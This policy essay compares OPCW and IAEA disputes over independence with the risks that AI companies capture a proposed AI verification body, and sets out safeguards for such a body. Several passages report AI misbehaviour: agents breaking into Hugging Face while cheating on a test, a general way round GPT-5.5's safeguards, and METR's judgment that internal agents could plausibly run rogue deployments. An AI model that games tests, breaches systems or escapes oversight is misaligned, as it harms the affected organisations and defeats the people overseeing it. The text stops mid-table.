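### An inquiry into the leak

OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias opened an inquiry in July 2019. His deputy, Odette Melono, led it with two outside investigators, as she told members in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020).

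OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) draws on interviews with 29 people. The investigators found that Henderson gave two professors a USB drive of highly protected files after the mission's team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. They also found that Whelan had discussed secret material with staff who had no need to know it, including after his contract ended in August 2018. Neither man cooperated with the inquiry, though Whelan had offered to do so on conditions that the OPCW rejected. The investigators could not establish who had put Henderson's paper online.

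If the facts are right, both men broke the rules, but this has no bearing on whether their science was sound. Syria's mission, though it represented the accused party, rightly asked why the OPCW had not addressed the content of the leaked documents. The secretariat replied that assessing the content had been outside the inquiry's scope (correspondence in Syria's Permanent Mission to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020).

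It also pointed out that the secretariat's own April 2018 notices had named Henderson as a member of the visiting team. The secretariat repeated that he had never belonged to the mission and did not mention the notices.

Arias nevertheless used the inquiry to dismiss the dissent. He told members that the two inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong", and that the men had seen only part of the evidence. The second point is partly fair, because the mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, when neither man was working on it. But it can't explain the missing toxicology opinion, because the mission obtained it while Whelan was still on the team.

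### The tribunal's ruling

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which overturned the decision because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges or followed due process. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in damages, compared with the €350,000 he had initially sought, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026).

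The judges had no power to decide what killed the victims at Douma, so their ruling did not vindicate Whelan's views, though his supporters said it did. In *Whistleblower vindicated*, Almassian concedes that the ruling was not a vindication of those views but presents it as a blow to the OPCW's credibility.

The case made documents public. The OPCW acknowledged that the toxicologists' information was not in the final report. This shows that the mission left the opinion out but not why, though Maté treats it as a confession of censorship. The OPCW also held against Whelan two letters he had sent to Arias in the spring of 2019 to complain about the omission. Writing to the head of the organisation is about the most discreet way a former employee can protest, so if that breaches secrecy, former employees cannot safely protest at all.

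Whelan adds that in August 2019 he asked two former colleagues to help him raise the matter, and that the chief of cabinet told them Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". According to Whelan, the chief of cabinet had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria. No conflict-of-interest rule seems to have stopped him from deciding whether Arias would hear a complaint about the report on that attack.

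### What a scientific review could have settled

The Investigation and Identification Team investigated the Douma attack from January 2021 to December 2022 and blamed a Syrian military helicopter for it, putting the death toll at 43. Arias said the gas had made both the basement and the upper floors lethal, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. A different toxicologist found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté replies that this expert considered only selected witness accounts and never addressed the foaming.

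The later investigation makes a staged attack look much less likely, because different people went back over the evidence with different experts. But the team belongs to the secretariat whose report was in dispute, so its work could not serve as an outside review. A panel of scientists from outside the OPCW, with access to the secret files, could have dealt with several questions in 2019:

- Can chlorine at very high concentrations cause such sudden collapse and foaming? The panel could have shown the German toxicologists and other specialists the same videos and floor plans.
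- Did the cylinders fall? Engineers could have run Henderson's measurements and those of the mission's three experts through the same models and found where the two diverged.
- Do the chlorinated compounds mean anything? The answer depends on background levels in Douma, and the panel might have found that the samples could not settle it.
- Did the evidence the mission left out weaken its conclusion? Reviewers could have compared the drafts line by line.

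The panel could not have established the cause of each death without autopsies. It would also have been poorly equipped to find out who deleted a passage and why, which requires investigators who can demand emails and question managers.

Henderson asked for a resolution through "the rigors of science and engineering", according to United Nations (2020). The proposals that reached governments were more political. In March 2019 the Executive Council voted down a proposed briefing by the whole mission, according to *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a paper by critics of the OPCW. In *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, the same critics demanded that every Syrian case be re-examined.

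A public hearing in front of delegates would have been a bad forum. Some of the delegates' governments had bombed Syria over Douma and others were Syria's allies, and a hearing might have endangered witnesses who had spoken anonymously. A closed panel would have avoided both problems, but the OPCW did not appoint one.

### Who authorised the state-level approach?

IAEA members challenged the agency's state-level approach to planning inspections before any particular finding was at stake. The agency used to plan inspections mainly by type of facility, so similar reactors in different countries received similar attention. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, it began to look at each state as a whole. Under the state-level approach, analysts list the routes by which a country could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building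 a hidden enrichment plant. They then choose the inspections most likely to detect each one.

In 2012, when the secretariat was preparing to extend this to many more states, Russia asked who had authorised it. Russia feared that the agency would rely on intelligence from hostile governments and judge states by their politics. Other states, including Iran, Argentina and Brazil, also had doubts. Russia had little of its own at stake, because it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and the agency inspects very little in Russia.

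The question was still fair, because a method that decides which countries get more inspections affects members' interests, and the Board had never voted on it as a whole. The secretariat answered that its existing agreements gave it the authority it needed.

That September the General Conference asked for an explanation. Amano provided one in August 2013, but several governments found it unclear, so he issued a much longer document a year later. In it the secretariat promised that the approach would create no new obligations. It also limited itself to six objective factors about each state, including the type of safeguards agreement, the country's nuclear industry and the agency's experience there. In September 2014 the Board took note of the document but did not formally approve it, and the agency then drew up plans for about 130 states.

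After two years of argument, members received written criteria they could later use to question the secretariat. Russia did not get a veto over the method, and no government got to decide what the agency would conclude about any country. Members cannot check the secretariat fully, because the plan for each country is confidential.

### Does autonomy improve results?

Ranjit Lall's 2017 study is the best-known attempt to measure whether more independent international organisations perform better. It compared some 50 of them, using donor governments' official evaluations to score performance and a staff survey to help gauge how free each organisation was in practice. Organisations with more practical freedom from governments performed better, while formal independence made little difference on its own. The freer organisations also tended to have strong partners outside governments, such as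 charities that could defend them.

The comparison covers a single period, so it cannot rule out that governments leave successful organisations alone. The staff reported their own freedom and may have overstated it. Donors mostly rate bodies that deliver aid or advice, where they can see some of the results, but nobody can score an inspectorate on the violations it missed.

In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), Dan Honig compared more than 14,000 aid projects run by nine agencies. Agencies that gave their field staff more freedom did better in unpredictable places and on work whose results are hard to measure. Tight control worked well where managers could easily count the results. Inspection includes both kinds of work. A supervisor can check whether a seal was intact, but judging whether a state has a secret programme takes discretion.

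Both studies measured freedom from day-to-day control. Neither compared organisations that accept outside review of their work with those that do not, so a Director-General cannot cite either study as a reason to refuse outside review.

### Reviewing methods without choosing the result

Members can safely intervene at two times. The first, as the state-level dispute shows, is before a method produces findings about any particular state, when members can ask what authority the method rests on, which factors count and how staff handle contrary evidence. The second is after publication, when reviewers can criticise a finding but can no longer stop it. Between the first draft and the final report, governments should have no access, except that the accused state has the right to comment.

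A review's conclusion also must not be decided in advance. In 2017 Russia tried to direct a conclusion when it offered to extend the Syria investigators' mandate if they re-examined the Khan Shaykhun attack. If reviewers find a serious flaw, the secretariat should give the case to staff who did not work on it and let them reach any conclusion the evidence supports. The reviewers' criticism and the secretariat's answer should both be public, except for anything that would expose a witness or a source.

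The hardest choice is who can start a review. Accused states would demand one every time if any government could start it, but a Director-General with sole authority might never do so. A written dissent from an inspector who worked on the case is a better trigger, because a government can't produce one without finding an inspector willing to sign it. Inspectors can already attach differing observations to an ordinary inspection report, but the Fact-Finding Mission worked under separate terms agreed with Syria.

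Whelan left the OPCW six months before the final report came out, so the right to dissent would have to last beyond an inspector's contract. Former staff would need to see at least the parts of the final draft that rely on their work, under the same secrecy agreement as before. Some dissents would be weak, and a few would come from people trying to help a government. The panel could reject those quickly and publish its reasons.

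## Who could capture an AI verification body

Nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly have to resist pressure from governments. An AI verification body would also have to resist pressure from the companies it inspects, because a handful of companies control the most capable models and the computers that run them, and employ most of the people who understand them. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese, so the body's two most powerful member states would also be home to most of the companies it inspects.

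No AI verification body exists yet, although several groups have proposed one. The best available evidence about who could capture one comes from the small organisations and government institutes that already test frontier developers' models. One of the most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems.

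### Testing by permission

A chemical plant has to admit OPCW inspectors because its government has ratified a treaty, but an AI evaluator generally has to ask the company for access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements in return for early access and send anything they want to publish to OpenAI for written approval. The sample contract treats whatever a tester discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, which would include a finding that the model is dangerous. A state inspected by the OPCW has no such control over the inspectors' report.

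OpenAI says it reviews reports only for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and others have published work after such reviews. But a company can use an accuracy review to dispute conclusions it dislikes.

A company whose permission investigators need can also limit their time. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

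Evaluators may also never see the version that the public gets. Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not test whether the fix worked in the final version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

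On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in the negotiations. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, though it does redact confidential information.

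On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR, an outside evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can criticise these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

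A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Their terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
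| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

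In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and none of the four projects checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

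Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen three colleagues dismissed will probably hesitate to answer an inspector frankly.

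According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, an AI company can choose its evaluators and end their access, so METR's good terms at Anthropic depend on Anthropic continuing to offer them.

### Who pays the evaluators

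METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls significant. Similarly, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies, refuses cash from these companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

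Free credits can give a developer influence over an evaluator, though less obviously than a salary would. Testing a model thoroughly means running it many times, and an evaluator that does much of its analysis with AI needs still more computing. By stopping the credits, a developer could make the work slower and more expensive without interfering in any finding.

Other evaluators take the companies' money. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in cash or credits, and says that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays directly for Faculty's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators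 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators rule out shares in the company and financial dependence on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people running the joint business have a reason to please Anthropic.

An AI company can also try to buy its evaluator, which no chemical company could do with the OPCW. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

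### Salaries and the next job

A verification body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as AI companies. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but governments pay less. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares. A treaty organisation on the UN pay scale could not match the companies' salaries.

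People also move between AI companies and the government institutes that test them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the British researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Their present salaries don't create such a conflict, but many could expect their next job to come from a company they had tested. OPCW inspectors often return to defence laboratories, but AI inspectors would be more likely to join the companies they inspected.

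The rules now under discussion mostly protect the companies. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, so that they cannot carry secrets to a rival. This might make them depend more on a single company. METR comes closer to protecting its own judgment, with a policy of disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

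### How small a treaty budget looks

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The OPCW's 2026 budget is about $91 million, or 0.013 per cent of that.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the OPCW also inspects an industry much richer than itself, and inspectors do not need to outspend a factory to count its chemical tanks. But AI inspectors might have to re-run a sample of a company's computing to check its declarations. The OPCW's whole budget would buy about 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each, while the largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips.

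Private funding for evaluation has grown quickly. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than three-quarters of the OPCW's annual budget, though the money may cover several years. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or more than twice the OPCW's budget each year. A new verification body could therefore have less money than the evaluators whose work it is meant to check, some of whom are paid by the companies it inspects.

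### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page, voluntary accord, summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

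The companies in the accord will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore pick an auditor that suits it, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. At the IAEA, by contrast, the member states choose the external auditor.

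The accord may also have made it easier to retreat from the September pledges. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access.

### How Britain lost early access

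Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most powerful models, and Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States. The institute still lost early access to new American models in September 2026.

Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, to the institute for testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model at the time. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports, citing Politico's sources, that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the policy by saying "they're American companies".

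*The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had already dropped the block (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute would get early access again. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about its permanence (quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

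The United States had no treaty obligation to let Britain test anything, so it broke no rule. A treaty could create that obligation. But the episode shows how easily a government can block testing, since a request to two companies was apparently enough to shut out a friendly and competent institute. NDTV Profit also reports that the American government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A similar order covering inspections would exclude most of an international secretariat's staff.

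China could do the same to inspectors who wanted to see its models. It could also object that evaluators who learned their work on American models would have inside knowledge of American companies but not Chinese ones. METR's first industry-wide risk report covered the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Beijing could call such evaluators an American inspectorate, and Washington could object that American secrets might reach China through them.

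### Tests that go out of date

A test for sarin still works after ten years, but AI tests become outdated much faster, partly because the models change and partly because the questions become too easy for them. METR's website used to list finding new security flaws among the things AI systems would probably be able to do one day. METR has removed the example because AI systems can now do it.

Reviews also have trouble keeping up with model releases. METR published comments on two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. By then Anthropic had released both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. But METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 appeared on release day, which shows that evaluators can be fast when the developer gives them the model early.

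The IAEA's members argued for two years over the state-level approach. A dispute that long over an AI test would probably outlast the models the test was meant for. If the governing organs had to approve each new test, as the OPCW's Conference approves inspection equipment, a few governments could exploit such delays without attacking any finding. They could hold up a new test and leave inspectors with a method that every developer already knew how to pass. Letting the secretariat choose the tests would avoid the delay, but its staff would have to learn which tests still work, and the companies would usually know first.

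### Credibility and rivalry

Some evidence suggests that capture is less likely than it sounds. A company gains little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody believes, and a capable one can help it by finding security flaws before attackers do. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

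METR's record is also evidence that companies don't reward only flattery. METR concluded in its risk report that AI agents inside the developers plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge. A METR employee had also found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. A few months later, Anthropic still gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator.

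But the companies made these concessions when they badly needed to be believed. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement. The companies may concede less when they are under less pressure. Credit-rating agencies also needed a reputation for honesty before 2008, yet they gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

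Competition between companies could make capture harder. Altman matched Amodei's pledge almost immediately, and each company would want inspectors to treat its rivals strictly. But the companies share an interest in keeping methods mild and reports short, and they will set standards together under the accord.

Rivalry between the United States and China might do more to prevent capture, because each would watch for signs that the other was steering the secretariat, and each has experts who could recognise a slanted finding. In Syria, however, rivalry between great powers mostly led Russia to veto the investigators' mandate. The two governments may also agree more than this argument assumes, since both would want to keep foreign inspectors away from their military AI work and their leading companies' secrets. They could do this without influencing any inspector, by writing a narrow mandate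 together before the body opened, much as the recognised nuclear-weapon states accept very little IAEA inspection of their own plants.

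## Safeguards an AI verification body would need

Many governments and scientists now want an international AI body, but few of them have proposed ways to keep it independent. On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway jointly launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed it, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). More than 30 countries have since backed it, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

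The appeal does not cover who would lead the institution, hire its staff or pay for it, or whether its staff could take instructions. That is normal for a one-page text, but governments will find these rules easiest to agree on now, before any of them knows who the first unwelcome finding will be about.

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for a body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. It would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually. CNA's report describes the body's tasks but does not mention its leadership, staff or budget. A public register would give some protection, because no government could quietly persuade the staff to ignore an incident that anyone can look up.

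At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). By the end of the summit he was asking members only to "begin discussions" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The United States and China have agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes any verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

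A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, argues that the new institution needs an independent technical body. She points to the OECD's convention against bribery, whose members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one". Under that rule, a country needs only one ally to block its own assessment, and the United States and China would each have one. She also notes that few countries have an AI ministry. Many delegates would therefore know little about AI, and companies would be keen to advise them.

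### Two treaty drafts

Two treaty drafts describe a verification organisation in detail. Both would ban AI training above a set amount of computing and create a technical staff to check compliance. They share much of their wording but differ on who would be in charge.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China are at first the only members of the Executive Council. The other draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. It follows the OPCW's structure, with a conference of all members and a council of 15 on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats.

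| | Finland–Norway appeal | Two-country council | Fifteen-country council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | Not mentioned | Four years, renewable once; the council can recall | The same, by a two-thirds vote of the council |
| Staff | Not mentioned | No hiring rules in the article on the organisation | Diplomats and technical experts from member states |
| Money | Not mentioned | Dues from council members only | Dues from all members, plus voluntary gifts for safety research |
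| Secrecy | Not mentioned | The council may share sensitive information with states it chooses | Logged access to companies' data; details of a declared training run stay secret unless it breaks the treaty |
| Ban on instructions | Not mentioned | None in the article on the organisation | None in the article on the organisation |

Neither draft states any grounds for recalling the head. In the larger council, ten members make a quorum. If the two-thirds majority counts only votes cast, seven governments could remove the head under the same rule that allowed Bustani's dismissal. In the two-country council, positive decisions need both governments' agreement, so neither could recall the head alone, but either could refuse a second term.

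The two-country draft also gives each council member a veto over "decisions" of the technical body. The article does not distinguish between changing a threshold and finding that a company has broken the ban, so a government could claim the right to veto a finding about itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own checks in parallel. A veto would therefore not settle the matter, but it would leave everyone else with two rival accusations.

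The commentary on the larger draft concedes that some states might not trust the agency to act independently of its most powerful members.

### The UN panel as a working example

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the UN created in August 2025, is the closest existing model for an AI verification body. Its 40 members summarise published research on non-military AI once a year, but it has no inspectors and no access to secret files.

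The rules for the UN's scientific panel on AI are in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and keep the disclosure up to date. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Donors may give money if the gifts are made public. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. This protects the panel better than the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

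The rules for the UN's AI panel have already shown some gaps. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but not to step aside when those interests are at stake, and it leaves the panel to write its own working rules. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but left out the amounts, the conditions and the members' declarations of interest. They did not allege capture. They asked for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that nobody could link to a particular output.

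Published declarations might also have helped with complaints about the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Inquirer quoted an American delegate who objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members.

Control of the panel's support staff is a subtler problem. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat. The resolution asks for support from across the UN system, but according to the United Nations, that office now coordinates the secretariat. A founding text for an AI verification body should state who employs the staff, because otherwise the most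 convenient existing office will probably end up employing them.

Experts on the scientific panel that supports the European Union's AI law should be independent of any company that provides AI systems (European Union, 2025). This rule is stricter than the UN panel's and would exclude the four technology company employees who serve on that panel.

### A single term for the head

The head of an AI verification body should serve a single six-year term. Members could end it early only for grave misconduct or inability to do the job, and only by a vote of two-thirds of all members after three judges from outside the governing organs had heard the case. The limits on removal are meant to prevent a dismissal like Bustani's, and the single term rules out a campaign against reappointment like the American one against ElBaradei.

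The rule costs little money, but AI changes a lot in six years, and a head who knows how to test today's models may not understand later ones. The judges could treat a persistent failure to do the work as inability, which would let members seek the head's removal without alleging misconduct.

Members would also need a way to act during a hearing, so that a head accused of passing one company's secrets to another, for example, could not keep reading the files. A suspension on full pay for up to 90 days would be enough, but hostile governments could use it as an easier alternative to dismissal. It should therefore require the same majority as dismissal and be available only once per term.

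### Caps on staff and waiting periods

The UN panel's cap of two members per company does not limit the industry's total share, so twenty companies with two members each could fill the panel. A verification body needs separate caps on members from each state, each former employer, and all AI developers combined.

An AI verification body with 200 technical staff might take no more than 30 from any one state, no more than ten who had worked at any one company in the past five years, and no more than 80 from all developers together. UNSCOM, whose teams were largely American and British, had no such limits.

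The Lowy Institute gives another reason to cap the number of nationals from the leading AI countries. A verifier from a country with its own frontier developers could be lenient with them, or use an inspection to learn a rival's methods. The institute recommends Australia, which has no frontier developers, but acknowledges that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral.

The caps will keep out some of the best candidates, since so few companies train the most capable models. Ten recent employees from one developer should still be enough to understand how that developer works, given that METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people. A bigger worry is that countries could treat the caps as entitlements. If the treaty allows the United States and China 30 staff each, both will expect to fill all 30 places.

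Inspectors also need waiting periods. They should not inspect a company within two years of working there, and for a year after leaving the body they should not work for any company they inspected. Staff already move from government test institutes to developers, so the hope of a job is likely to influence some results, though no published case shows that it has.

If staff stay five years on average, 40 of the 200 will leave each year. If half of them want to join a company they have inspected, and the body pays each of them $200,000 to wait a year, it will spend $4 million a year. Recruitment is a larger problem than the expense, because a year away from the newest models sets a researcher back, so some of the best people will not apply.

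The body could not easily enforce a waiting period on former staff. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. The body could stop paying former inspectors who took a job before the period ended, but a company offering $300,000 would more than make up for the lost pay. The treaty should instead require members to forbid companies from hiring inspectors during the waiting period.

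### Instructions from companies

The ban on instructions could read: "Staff shall not seek or receive instructions from any government, any company or any other source outside the organisation." Naming companies leaves less room to dispute whether the ban covers them than the word "source" alone would.

Companies do not sign treaties, so each member state would also have to make it an offence for a company to try to influence the staff, including by threatening to withdraw access or computing credits. The body would accept no staff on loan from companies it inspects, since lent staff caused much of UNSCOM's trouble. It would also refuse any contract that required a company's approval before publication, as OpenAI's sample contract for testers does. A company could mark trade secrets for removal, and the body would decide whether to remove them.

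The body would lose some free expertise this way. It would also be guarding against the rarer kind of influence. A company that wants a mild report has little need to give orders, because inspectors depend on its engineers to explain how its systems work, and the engineers can choose what to explain. A log of these conversations, open to outside reviewers, would make a pattern of influence easier to spot. Engineers may talk less freely if their conversations are logged, so the log should record who met, when and on what subject, but not what they said.

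### Where the tests take place

An AI verification body should have its own test laboratory and have outside laboratories repeat the most important tests. At least one of them should be from a country not allied with the tested company's home state. The British institute's loss of early access in September 2026 showed the danger of relying on a single national laboratory. The body's laboratory might start with 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $30 million.

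The OPCW can send soil samples to several laboratories because the samples have little value to thieves. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be a company's most valuable secret, and sending copies to three outside laboratories would give thieves three more targets. The verification body could address this risk by having the laboratories send their tests to the model instead. Staff would run the tests in a sealed room at the company or at the body's own laboratory, and each laboratory would receive only the results of its own tests.

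The body could also adapt the OPCW's practice of sending laboratories control samples alongside real ones. It would train a model to hide a known dangerous skill and include it among the models it sends out for testing. A laboratory that declared this model harmless would have to explain the error before it got more work.

Investigators who use AI agents to read records face a conflict of interest that chemists do not, because the company under investigation may have made the agents. The body should analyse a company's records with a model from another developer, even if that model is worse.

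### Inspectors accepted as a list

States should accept the whole list of inspectors when they join, and should be able to refuse only a limited number of individuals each year. Any refusal would take effect after 30 days. Companies could not refuse inspectors. In 2023, Iran removed about a third of the IAEA's experienced enrichment inspectors, and no rule stopped it.

A general cap on refusals would not have helped. A state allowed to refuse 10 per cent of a list of 200 could refuse 20 people, which could include 20 of the 24 in a specialist group. The cap has to apply to each specialism, which would limit refusals in that group to two.

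The list also needs protection from domestic orders such as the US order that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Tucker and colleagues write that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without a process set out in law. An AI treaty would have to exempt inspectors from such orders.

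States will be more worried about spies at an AI verification body than at the OPCW, because an inspector with access to frontier models would be far more useful to a spy agency than one who visits pesticide plants. The body could reduce the risk by never letting inspectors work alone or copy a model. The United States and China may still want an unlimited right to refuse inspectors, and a limit on that right is the safeguard they seem least likely to accept.

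### Copies of the evidence

The fifteen-country draft keeps information about a declared training run inside the agency unless it finds a violation. Companies would welcome that confidentiality, but if the staff wrongly cleared a run, under pressure or by mistake, nobody outside the agency could check the decision.

The body could protect its evidence by encrypting the archive and splitting the key among five holders, such as governments from different regions, so that any three could open it together but any two would learn nothing. Mathematicians have known how to do this since 1979. In general, if opening the archive requires k of n holders, any k of them can open it secretly and any n − k + 1 can keep it shut.

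| Holders | Needed to open | Can open it secretly | Can keep it shut |
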